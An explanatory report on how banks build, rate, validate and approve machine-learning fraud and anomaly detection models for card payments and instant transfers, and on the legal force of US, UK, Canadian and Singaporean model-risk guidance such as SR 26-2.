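# How machine-learning fraud and anomaly detection in payments is tested and approved before use

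## How payment fraud models work and who oversees them

Payment fraud detection is the screening of card payments and bank transfers for signs of crime. A criminal may use a stolen card number, break into a customer's bank account, or trick the customer into sending money. Banks and card networks do much of this screening with machine-learning models, programs that learn from large sets of past data instead of following instructions written by a person. The model uses what the bank knows about a payment to calculate a fraud score, a number that expresses how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The bank acts on that score, often within a fraction of a second and without human review.

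A bad fraud model lets thefts through and stops honest customers from paying. Banks therefore put a new model through a series of tests and approvals before letting it act on real payments. The checks needed depend largely on when the model scores a payment and how much time there is afterwards to undo a mistake. Card payments and instant transfers differ sharply on both points.

### A card payment

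When a customer buys shoes online, the shop sends the card details to its acquirer, the bank or other firm that processes its payments. The acquirer then sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it (Visa, 2026). According to Chase, which both issues cards and processes payments for merchants, the network can also decline the request before passing it on.

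The network can calculate a fraud score while the request is in transit. Visa says on its *Risk Essentials* product page that it evaluates more than 500 attributes of each payment in about a millisecond, drawing on up to two years of the account's history. Mastercard (2024) reports that the newer version of its scoring service takes less than 50 milliseconds. These are sellers' figures, and they measure speed, not accuracy. Visa shares the score as advice with the cardholder's bank, which decides whether to approve the payment, decline it or follow up with the customer. The bank may also run its own model, so two models from two companies can contribute to a single refusal.

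Authorizing a card payment does not move any money. According to Stripe's *Card authorization explained*, it only confirms that the customer has the funds or credit. The money starts to move at capture, when the merchant's side requests it, and most authorizations lapse after five to ten days. Capture is followed by settlement, in which the money passes between the banks. Fraud discovered an hour after approval can therefore often be reversed. The merchant can cancel the order before capture, and the customer's bank can later dispute the charge through the card network.

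### An instant transfer

An instant bank transfer leaves much less room to stop fraud. FedNow, which the Federal Reserve launched in July 2023, settles individual transfers within seconds at any hour of any day. The sending bank's best chance to stop a fraudulent payment is before releasing it, so its model scores the transfer then.

*PixSim* (2026), which simulates fraud on Brazil's instant payment system Pix, shows the kind of data a fraud model can use. Its scoring model uses the amount, the hour, the channel, whether the device and the payee are new, and the sender's last 90 days of activity. It also uses a central directory's records on the receiving account, including the account's age, the number of payments it has settled and any fraud markers against it. On the simulated data, the twelve-month count of settled payments, used on its own, separated victims' transfers from ordinary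 ones better than the amount or the newness of the payee did. It is uncertain how far this result applies to real payments, because the simulator's designers also designed the fraudsters' behaviour. Still, payment operators evidently think the receiving account matters. In the United States, Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® network intelligence API empowers participants to send payments with confidence* (2026) announced a feed of data on receiving accounts, open to early adopters from 28 April 2026, to help sending banks decide whether to proceed with, hold or review a transfer.

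Once the bank releases the transfer, it passes through four stages, which the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2025) lay out:

1. Validation. FedNow checks the message, the two banks and the transaction limit. It also applies any list of barred accounts, and any ceilings on the number or total value of payments, that the banks have set up.
2. Response. The receiving bank accepts the payment, rejects it, or "accepts without posting", which means that it takes the money but keeps it from its customer while it investigates. It normally has until midnight Eastern Time on the next business day to finish.
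3. Settlement. The Reserve Banks debit one bank and credit the other, and the transfer is final.
4. Notification. Both banks get confirmation, and after an ordinary acceptance the receiving bank makes the money available within a few seconds.

The fraud checks in the first stage have a time limit. If one takes too long, FedNow skips it, lets the payment continue towards settlement and logs a warning that the bank can look up later. After settlement, the sending bank can ask for the money back, normally within 60 days, but the receiving bank decides whether to return it, and the account may be empty by then.

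European rules set a similar pace, requiring the receiving provider to make the money available or reject the transfer within ten seconds of receipt of the order (Payment Expert, 2026). According to *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, this removed two safeguards: the overnight window in which banks ran their analyses in bulk, and the delay before settlement in which they could still recall funds. Fraud teams lost both safeguards too. The EU rules also require the payer's bank to offer to verify the payee's identity before it asks the customer to authorise the transfer, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

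### Rules, supervised models and anomaly detectors

Hand-written rules are the oldest tool for stopping payments. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing such rules, describes each one as a condition joined to an action, such as declining a payment or raising an alert if the amount exceeds a risky level. Staff can switch a rule on or off at any time, and they need an order of priority for rules that conflict. The FedNow ceilings are such rules. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* describes how banks can set them separately for different groups of customers, a feature introduced when the maximum transfer doubled from $500,000 to $1 million. Anyone who reads a rule can work out what it will do to a given payment, but a fraudster who guesses the ceiling can stay just under it.

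A supervised model replaces the hand-written condition with a pattern learned from examples. Its developers collect past payments labelled fraudulent or legitimate, and a training program adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The *PixSim* scorer, which is a common type of model, consists of 200 small decision trees built one after another, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. Nobody can see the trees' combined effect at a glance, but the model can weigh dozens of weak signals together, which no one could do by hand.

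A supervised model depends heavily on its labels. Some come from customers who report a theft, perhaps weeks later, and others come from the bank's own investigators. In the card system that *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes, each alert sets off an investigation that produces the label. The current model's alerts therefore partly determine which labeled examples the next model learns from. A supervised model is also weakest against fraud unlike anything in its training data.

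Developers train an anomaly detector mainly on normal behaviour, so that it can measure how far a new payment departs from the usual. One design is a neural network that compresses the data on each payment into a much smaller set of numbers, then reconstructs the original data from them. After training, the network reconstructs ordinary payments well and unusual ones badly, and the size of the error serves as the score. *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) proposes a detector that uses this score to flag payments, with the aim of catching new kinds of fraud. The detector runs its slow routine for explaining scores only on flagged payments, to keep its response time under 50 milliseconds.

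An isolation forest detects anomalies without a neural network. It repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each record from the rest. Unusual records take fewer splits. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) describe the method in *Model Validation Practice in Banking* and recommend it for finding suspect entries in training data, but it can also score live payments.

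Most unusual payments are legitimate, which is a problem for anomaly detection. A deposit on a house, for example, is one of the most unusual payments many people ever make. A supervised model is trained on some evidence of which unusual payments turned out to be fraud, whereas an anomaly detector on its own can only identify that a payment is unusual.

Banks can usually combine a machine-learning model with rules. In *ARMS*, the model runs first and its score becomes one more input to the rules, for instance "accept if the score is below 0.5". Visa and Mastercard both sell tools for writing rules, or ready-made sets of them, alongside their scores. When a bank combines the two, testing only the model leaves out the rules that also help decide what happens to a customer's payment.

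### From score to action

A bank blocks a payment, holds it or sends it for review when the payment's score is above a threshold the bank has chosen. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) uses two thresholds. The system approves payments below the lower one, declines those at or above the upper one and sends the rest to review. A bank can also ask for extra authentication, such as a code or a confirmation in its app, or freeze the account so that no more money can leave it. Extra authentication works well against a thief with a stolen password, but it does little against a swindler on the phone, because the real customer is there to enter the code.

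*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes what happens after a retail bank scores a payment. Rules turn the score into an alert, which goes first to the customer and then, if the customer does not answer, to a fraud specialist. The specialist's work is slow and expensive, which limits how many alerts a bank can handle, so the alert threshold may depend as much on staffing as on statistics.

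A false positive is a legitimate payment or customer that the model flags as fraudulent. Recall is the share of all frauds that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds. *Navigating the Complexity of Models and Model Validation in Financial Crimes* (Aylmer, 2025) lists precision and recall among the standard measures for fraud models. Both measures and the number of false positives depend on the threshold, so a model has no single recall or precision until someone fixes it. A lower threshold catches more fraud but usually stops more honest customers too. *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework for Real-Time Online Banking Transaction Fraud* (2026) fixes the threshold during testing and keeps it constant once the model goes live. The *Dual-Path* detector's threshold changes in use, which makes it harder to know in advance what a bank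 is approving.

### Who oversees what

Three kinds of public authority have an interest in these models, each for different reasons. One is the bank's supervisor, which oversees safety and soundness, meaning that the bank keeps its risks within what it can bear. Supervisors treat a fraud model as one of many models that could cause losses if wrong. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share this work. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, is responsible for it.

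A consumer or conduct regulator, such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, is concerned with how the bank treats its customers. For example, a model might keep freezing the accounts of people new to the country because they have little payment history. The bank may lose hardly any money as a result, and its supervisor may see no threat to its soundness, but the conduct regulator would still want to know why customers were left unable to pay their rent.

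The overseer of the payment system, often the central bank, monitors whether the shared system through which banks pay one another keeps running and whether its rules limit the risks that one participant can create for the rest. A central bank may also operate a payment system, which is a separate role. The Federal Reserve operates FedNow, but its Board has only limited authority over private payment systems and, by its own account, has historically exerted its influence mainly by providing services. Offering banks a fraud check does not mean that an operator has evaluated the models those banks run themselves.

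### From development to full use

The path of a new fraud model inside a bank runs roughly as follows:

1. The bank writes down what the model is for and rates how much will depend on it.
2. Developers gather past payments, choose the inputs and train the model.
3. They test it on past payments that they kept out of the training, and propose a threshold.
4. People who did not build the model validate it, which means that they assess its design, data and results and whether it suits its intended use.
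5. A committee or senior manager approves it, perhaps with limits on its use.
6. The bank runs it in parallel with the current model, scoring live payments without acting on the scores.
7. The bank releases it in stages, starting with a small share of payments.
8. The model goes into full use, and the bank keeps monitoring it.

The order of these steps can vary. A bank may start parallel running before the validators finish, so that they have live results to judge, and may give final approval only after that. The work of developers and validators also overlaps. Sudjianto and Zhang, who draw on more than a decade of practice under the older American guidance SR 11-7, want developers to begin some validation work early, provided that independent reviewers examine it critically. The first five steps have close counterparts in SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, but it does not mention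 parallel running or staged release by name.

The bank gives the approval in the fifth step. Regulators do approve some models. For example, a bank in the European Union needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own credit-risk model to calculate its capital requirement. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, contains no such requirement for fraud models and leaves each bank responsible for its own practices.

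A supervisor can examine how the bank decided to use the model: who validated it, what they found, and whether anyone acted on the findings. This examination may come long after the model has started blocking payments, and it relies heavily on the bank's own records. *Developing and monitoring AI-based payment fraud models*, a 2023 Deloitte briefing, therefore advises banks to document their tests in a form they can give to regulators. If a bank did not record why it chose a threshold, an examiner has little evidence for judging that choice beyond the model's effects on customers since then.

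## What counts as a model and how its risk is rated

Before anyone tests a new fraud check, the bank has to decide whether the check is a model. A model goes into the bank's inventory, gets a risk rating and then goes to validation. A check that is not a model may get much lighter treatment. Under SR 11-7, American banks often treated even collections of simple rules as models. SR 26-2 defines a model more narrowly, and some common fraud detectors are now close to the boundary of that definition.

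### The old definition and the dispute over monitoring systems

SR 11-7 covered almost any method that used theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The Federal Reserve and the other agencies divided a model into three components: one takes in data and assumptions, one turns them into estimates, and one reports the estimates in a form the business can use. A method counted as a model even if its inputs were entirely expert judgement, as long as its output was quantitative.

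This broad wording led to a dispute over the software that banks use to find money laundering. The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to look for money laundering and report what they find. Their software works much as fraud software does, using rules and scores to raise alerts for staff to investigate, so most of the arguments also apply to fraud software.

On 9 April 2021 the three banking agencies issued SR 21-8, published as the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021). They left each bank to decide whether an individual system was a model, and the bank could use the three components as a test. They gave two examples of tools that probably were not models: a simple stand-alone tool that flags payments on a single factor, such as a value above some limit, and a system that adds up cash transactions for a compulsory report. Whatever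 a bank called its system, it still had to manage the risks soundly.

A bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2021) set 11 June as the deadline for comments on the subject, and the American Bankers Association, the banks' main trade body, responded that day. In its *Request for Information and Comment* (2021), two of the association's vice presidents argued that monitoring rules are not models, because an alert does not estimate a probability or predict anything. They complained that supervisors treated most compliance systems as models by default, simply because the systems were important. At one bank, examiners had decided that the program for rating customers' risk was not a model but that sanctions screening, which applies rules based on lists of names, was. The definition would suggest nearly the opposite. Another bank had about 60 monitoring rules that together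 counted as one model, and its examiners expected it to validate every rule.

The label could also slow a bank down. Several bankers told the association that when they could not tell whether a change was big enough to need a new validation, they delayed or abandoned it. That would be a serious problem for a fraud team that needs a new rule on the day a new scam appears.

The letter relies on anonymous accounts from banks, which would save money if fewer systems counted as models, and it gives no figures on how often such disputes arose. Its evidence of inconsistency is still fairly persuasive, because for each of the four main types of compliance system, some banks called it a model and others did not, and bank size did not explain the difference. The argument about alerts is weaker. A system that calculates a probability and compares it with a threshold also produces a yes-or-no alert,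 so the form of the output cannot determine whether a system is a model. It matters more whether the alert is based on an estimate.

### The 2026 definition

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the other two agencies, replaced both SR 11-7 and SR 21-8. The old and new definitions compare as follows:

| Part of the definition | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
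|---|---|---|
| Kind of method | A "quantitative method, system, or approach" | The same, but it must be "complex" |
| What the method applies | "Statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" | "Statistical, economic, or financial theories" |
| What it does | Turns input data into quantitative estimates | The same |
| Expert judgement as input | Allowed, if the output is quantitative | Not mentioned |
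| Simple arithmetic | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Deterministic rules | Not mentioned | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind their design or use |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope of the guidance |

Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) interprets the change as an attempt to bring fewer systems under the guidance and to help banks that were unsure about their simpler tools. The banks largely got what they had asked for in 2021 on hand-set rules. However, they did not get the examples they wanted, and they lost the two in SR 21-8 when it was withdrawn.

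The agencies did not define "complex", though complexity now helps determine whether a system is a model and is also one of the factors that make a model riskier. A bank could argue that a scoring formula with four inputs is too simple to be a model, even if the bank uses it to decide a million payments a day.

The loss of "mathematical" and "techniques" may matter more for fraud detection, because some machine-learning methods are procedures that work well in practice without much theory behind them. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, suggests that the new definition may leave out methods such as k-means clustering, which sorts customers into groups by assigning each one to the nearest group centre, recalculating the centres and repeating. CRA warns that falling outside the definition does not make such a tool less risky.

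Other countries have kept wider definitions. The British definition, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), still includes mathematical theories and techniques, which the American definition has dropped. Canada's supervisor, according to CRA, counts practically any algorithm that turns data into an output as a model. An international bank may therefore have to list a detector as a model in London and Toronto but not in New York.

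### Six fraud systems under the new definition

If a manager limits customers to five payments an hour because that seems sensible, the limit is clearly not a model. The software only counts payments and compares the count with a fixed number that has no theory behind it.

A gradient-boosted classifier, such as the 200-tree scorer in *PixSim*, is clearly a model. It is complex, applies statistical theory and estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. It is also deterministic once trained, since the same inputs always produce the same score. A bank cannot exclude a system from the definition just by showing that it is deterministic, because the exclusion also requires that the system have no theory behind it.

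A language-model agent that reads fraud alerts, looks up the customer's history and closes the alerts it finds harmless is just as clearly outside the guidance, because it is both generative AI, which produces new content from patterns in its training data, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of actions. But the systems around it may still count as models. CRA notes that agents often contain traditional models, and this one probably relies on a fraud score from a model the guidance covers. The agent's decisions may also become training labels for the next classifier. If it closes real frauds as harmless, that classifier will learn to let similar payments through, so the people who validate the classifier need to know who or what produced the labels.

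The payment limit is harder to classify if it is based on statistics. Suppose an analyst studies a year of payments, finds that 99.9% of honest customers never make more than five in an hour, and sets the same limit as the manager did. The software works exactly as before, but its design now rests on some statistical theory, so the exclusion for deterministic rules may not apply. To count as a model, the limit would still have to be complex and produce a quantitative estimate, and it seems to meet neither condition. A bank could reasonably leave it out of the inventory and keep a record of the analysis. Sixty such limits, tuned together on past fraud, would be harder to classify, because together they might well be complex.

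Whether an isolation forest counts as a model is also disputable, though inclusion seems the better reading. One could call its counting of random splits a heuristic, as CRA does with k-means, and it is not obvious what real-world quantity the score estimates. But the score is an average over many randomly built trees, which is a statistical procedure. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also state that their principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. That does not quite settle the question, because a system has to be a model before it can be an AI model, but it would be odd for the agencies to expressly include AI and leave out a standard method of anomaly detection.

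The hardest system to classify is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that a bank has trained on customers' payment histories. It learns by predicting the next payment in each history, or one that the developers have hidden. The network then summarises each history as a list of numbers, which the bank feeds into an ordinary classifier. The agencies do not define "generative", so it is unclear whether the guidance covers this system. It does if the word describes what a system does in use, because the bank never has the network generate anything. But a network trained to predict the next payment could also produce invented histories, so it is arguably generative if the word describes what a system is capable of.

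If "generative" is read in the wider sense, the guidance would cover the classifier but not the network that supplies its most important inputs. Validators who followed that boundary would examine only the classifier and could miss an error in the network's summaries. The agencies include dependencies between models in their account of model risk, which is a good reason to assess the two parts together.

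### What applies to the excluded AI

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to it. Each bank has to work out suitable controls for itself. The agencies also announced in April 2026 that they planned to ask for information on model risk and on banks' use of AI.

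A commentary in American Banker agrees that the old framework did not fit large language models, but argues that removing it without a replacement is dangerous. Tolomia (2026), writing for Quartz, relays a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, who described the talks mainly as fact-finding. A bank that uses an AI agent to close fraud alerts should therefore expect questions about it, even though SR 26-2 gives little guidance on how to answer them well.

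### Financial consequences and harm to customers

SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" when a bank makes decisions based on wrong or misused model output. Its examples were financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. SR 26-2 uses the phrase "adverse financial consequences".

Neither text mentions harm to customers as a separate kind of model risk. Under the old one, an examiner could at least argue that wrongly blocking thousands of people would damage the bank's reputation. That argument had already become much weaker at the Federal Reserve, which announced on 23 June 2025 that it would no longer include reputational risk in its examination programs.

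The example of a hypothetical bank shows how much the added word could matter. The bank handles 2 million retail payments a day, averaging $80 each, and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones, or about 2,000 payments worth $160,000. If the bank earns 1% on each payment and none of the customers tries again, it loses about $1,600 a day. That loss is trivial for a bank of that size, but 2,000 customers a day are unable to pay for something.

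The agencies do not specify that the financial consequences must fall on the bank, so the definition, read literally, could include a customer's late fee. But they measure a model's importance by its significance to the bank's own business decisions, which suggests they mainly had the bank's losses in mind. Harm to customers would then count when the bank loses money through fines, compensation or closed accounts. CRA makes a similar point about unfair lending and failures to detect money laundering, which often begin as legal problems and become financial ones. It advises banks to keep weighing non-financial consequences too. That seems sensible for fraud models, because a bank may block many customers before it sees a financial loss.

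### How SR 26-2 builds up a rating

The agencies build model risk up from several parts:

- Inherent risk comes from the model itself. It grows with the model's complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions, and it also depends on the quality of the inputs and limits in the data.
- Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure it in numbers, for instance by the value of the payments that the model scores.
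- Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps the bank to meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither.

A model's exposure and purpose together determine its materiality. The bank then considers inherent risk together with materiality to rate the overall model risk, so a complicated model that nobody relies on can have a low rating. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that either high exposure or an important purpose can be enough to make a model highly material, so a bank should not simply average the two.

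A model's risk also depends on how the bank uses it. A well-built classifier trained on card payments could be quite risky if the bank uses it on instant transfers, where both the frauds and the customers' habits differ. The bank also has to consider its models together. If two of them rely on the same outside data service to recognise customers' phones, one fault in that service could cause errors in both.

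SR 11-7 also called materiality important, but Sullivan & Cromwell note that it had no framework for assessing materiality. The new guidance has one, though without a formula or scale. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models need more thorough oversight. According to CRA, many banks believe they already know which models are material but will need considerable work to quantify exposure.

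### Two systems rated

The imaginary bank has a second system, an anomaly detector that sorts fraud alerts for its analysts. Rules raise 1,000 alerts a day, the detector puts the most unusual payments at the top, and the analysts have time for 300. The detector cannot block anything. A bank might rate the two systems like this:

| | Classifier that can block any retail payment | Detector that ranks alerts |
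|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | High: complex, with late and incomplete labels | Medium to high: needs few labels for training, but is hard to test without them |
| Exposure | High: scores $160 million of payments a day | Low to medium: affects the order of 1,000 alerts |
| Purpose | High: limits the bank's fraud losses | Medium: directs analysts' time |
| Materiality | High | Low to medium |
| Overall model risk | High | Medium |

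These ratings are judgements, and another bank could defend different ones, especially for the detector. The detector only ranks alerts, but nobody reads the 700 at the bottom, so ranking a real fraud there has much the same effect as clearing it. The exposure therefore depends partly on staffing. If the bank cut its team so that analysts could read only 100 alerts a day, the detector would become more important even if its code stayed the same.

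The detector's risk rating could also rise if the bank used it for a new purpose. For example, the detector would be helping the bank meet a legal duty if the bank used the same ranking to choose which suspicious payments to investigate for Bank Secrecy Act reports. Automatically closing low-ranked alerts would also be a new use, and the bank should rate the detector again before starting.

### Reversibility, autonomy and other factors

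On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence", its new term for artificial intelligence. The framework does not bind banks. It covers fraud detection and payments, but the OCC notes in a footnote that it applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the principles of SR 26-2 already apply to other systems. A bank can still use the framework's list of risk factors for an ordinary classifier.

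The law firm Morrison Foerster gives that list in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may consider how serious and reversible the system's decisions are and how they affect customers and finances. It may also consider the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well staff can explain its output, and where the system came from. The remaining factors are the system's permissions and which other systems depend on it or supply it. Unlike SR 26-2's account of materiality, the list explicitly includes the effect on customers.

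How easily a mistake can be undone depends largely on what the bank does with a score. A legitimate customer who has to confirm a payment in an app loses a few seconds, while one whose account the bank freezes may wait days for access. The bank can therefore lower a classifier's risk without retraining it, by responding more mildly to doubtful scores. Letting a fraudulent instant transfer through is often harder to undo than a false alarm.

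On autonomy, the OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, someone approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The classifier works too fast for staff to approve each action, so the most the bank can do is have them watch the share of payments it blocks and switch the classifier off if that share jumps. The ranking detector has a human in the loop for the 300 alerts that analysts read, but not for the other 700.

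The factors are most useful for the agent that closes fraud alerts, since SR 26-2 does not cover it. The agent's risk depends heavily on its permissions. If it can only mark an alert as closed, staff can check a sample each day and reopen any alerts closed by mistake. If closing an alert also releases a held instant transfer, a mistake may send a customer's savings to a thief before anyone sees it, so the agent should have a much higher risk rating even if its error rate is the same.

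The OCC suggests that banks base a system's risk rating on its potential consequences, human oversight and how much agency it has, rather than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The same reasoning applies to fraud rules that are too simple to count as models under SR 26-2. Bank of America's filter for unemployment-benefit cards used three indicators and locked many legitimate customers out of their money.

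## The legal force of model-risk standards in the United States, United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

Suppose the imaginary bank releases its payment classifier without any independent person having assessed it. What a supervisor can do about that depends on the legal force of the standard the bank has ignored. The standards in the United States, Britain, Canada and Singapore recommend broadly similar checks for a new model, but they differ a good deal in what can happen to a bank that skips them. There are four main possibilities:

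- Guidance is a supervisor's description of sound practice. Banks may choose other practices. SR 26-2 is guidance.
- A supervisory expectation is not law either, but a bank that departs from one must be ready to explain itself, and the supervisor can mark the bank down or press for changes if the explanation is poor. Britain's SS1/23, Canada's Guideline E-23 and Singapore's proposed AI guidelines are of this kind.
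- A binding rule is law, so breaking it is enough for a penalty. New York's Part 504 is one, though it concerns money laundering and sanctions, not fraud. European Union law also has binding duties on fraud monitoring.
- Prior approval means that a bank may not use a model until an authority agrees. None of the instruments named here requires it for a fraud model.

Two American documents from autumn 2026, OCC Bulletin 2026-54 and a playbook from the state regulators, do not fit the list well because they are meant for examiners rather than banks.

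### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 on 4 April 2011, a few years after a financial crisis in which banks had relied on badly flawed models of mortgage risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many of the smaller state-chartered banks, adopted it only in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC expected it to have little relevance for banks with less than $1 billion in assets, unless their models were significant, complex or unusually risky.

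SR 11-7 was guidance in name, but many banks experienced it as a requirement. Examiners compared banks' practices with it, and in 2021 the OCC gave its examiners a handbook booklet on how to do so. A bank could in theory refuse to follow it, but a refusal might lead to a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to fix, and findings left open can lower a bank's supervisory rating. The bank that complained to the American Bankers Association about having to validate some 60 monitoring rules evidently believed it had no choice.

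The agencies had already tried to limit this by stating in 2018, and writing into formal rules in 2021, that guidance does not have the force of law and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. Those rules constrain the agencies, not the banks. The distinction between guidance and binding requirements was never very sharp, because examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice when they criticise a bank on other grounds.

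On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. They narrowed the definition of a model and dropped the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year to check whether it still worked as intended and whether the existing validation was enough. SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval and states that the timing of validation varies with the model's purpose and method, how often the bank changes it, and the limits of the data. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

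This change may matter less for a fraud model than it first appears. Fraudsters can change their methods within weeks, so banks have to monitor the model much more often than once a year to catch a decline in time. But the annual review also made someone ask whether the original validation still covered what the model was doing. Without a scheduled review, a bank that has extended a classifier from card payments to instant transfers may not check whether the validation still applies.

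The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet and the 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Its examiners therefore lost their most detailed procedures for reviewing an ordinary statistical model, and SR 26-2 is much more general.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a group of several dozen among the more than 4,000 American banks. The threshold does not exempt smaller banks, and the agencies give different accounts of when the guidance applies to them. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the guidance generally does not apply to smaller banks' models unless those banks have significant exposure to model risk. The OCC says the guidance applies to all community banks, subject to the limitations in the text.

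Both versions can still apply to a smaller bank if it has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that moves money for several popular payment apps might well be covered, since it could be scoring more transfers than a bank ten times its size. A bank of the same size that lends to local farmers and buys its fraud scores from a card network probably would not be. Its fraud checks would depend on its own internal policies, which the agencies trust to be appropriate to its size and risks.

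### What the agencies will and will not criticise

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, which seems to remove the supervisor's main means of enforcing it. A footnote preserves part of that power. The agencies may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices", if these stem from insufficient management of model risk.

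The sentence adds little legally, because the 2021 rules cited in the footnote already stated the same about all guidance. Its practical effect could be larger, because a compliance officer who reads SR 26-2 learns on the second page that it is not a list of duties. SR 11-7 contained no such sentence, so an officer who read only that guidance could easily have mistaken it for one.

In its covering letter, the FDIC adds a qualifier, saying that non-compliance with the guidance "alone" will not result in criticism. An examiner could still criticize a bank for a missing validation found together with, say, a run of unexplained fraud losses. The footnote in the joint text has much the same effect, so the FDIC probably does not intend to be stricter than the other agencies.

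In the case of the unvalidated classifier, an examiner may not write that the bank failed to follow SR 26-2. The examiner may write that it is unsafe to put an unassessed model in charge of $160 million of payments a day, but then has to argue the danger from the facts: how much fraud the classifier could let through, how soon anyone would notice, and whether the bank could switch back to the old model. That is harder than pointing to a missing report, especially before anything has gone wrong.

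Penalties can be heavy after a failure. In July 2022 the OCC fined Bank of America $125 million over the unemployment-benefit cards, whose fraud filter had locked legitimate customers out of their money well over a year earlier. The OCC cited unsafe or unsound practices and violations of law, the same two grounds that the footnote preserves.

How much the footnote preserves depends on what "unsafe or unsound" means. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit the term to imprudent practices that have materially harmed a bank's finances or are likely to, or that present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Under that definition, using a classifier that might let through very large frauds could still count as unsafe or unsound, but using one that wrongly blocks 2,000 payments a day and costs the bank about $1,600 in lost income almost certainly could not. In the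 second case, an examiner would have to find a breach of consumer law instead.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

In April 2026 the agencies promised to publish their request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they had apparently not done so by early December. In late September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) still reported that the federal agencies had put agentic AI outside their guidance that year. The request would be a set of public questions and would not create any duties for banks, though the agencies may later turn the answers into guidance.

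The OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. It introduces a framework for examiners, with risk factors that can help a bank rate a system. The term "super intelligence" comes from Executive Order 14434, published in the Federal Register on 2 October 2026. The OCC explains that it means the technologies that federal law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It does not mean a machine cleverer than people. The statutory definition covers systems that make predictions or decisions for goals set by humans, so the term applies even to a classifier made of 200 small decision trees.

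The OCC's framework has less legal force than SR 26-2. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and tells examiners not to treat the technology as a separate category of risk. The OCC plans to keep revising the text. It says an AI system helped write the current version, which a human reviewed, edited and approved.

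Sixteen components, in six groups, cover topics from a system's purpose to its internal audit. Several apply before first use. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may write down what a system is and is not for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The bank may also assess the risk of each use before deployment and give someone authority to approve the system at important points in its life. For more consequential systems, it may test how staff would detect a failure, contain it and carry on without the system.

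The list uses the word "may" throughout, but an OCC examiner could still ask what permissions an agent that closes fraud alerts has, or who would notice if it began closing thousands of them overnight. OCC examiners now have a fairly detailed aid for the newest systems, on which banks have no guidance, but only general principles for the ordinary classifiers that still make many payment decisions.

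### State examiners and New York's Part 504

State regulators have moved in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number. Many of the largest banks, however, have national charters. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that the framework also covers generative AI.

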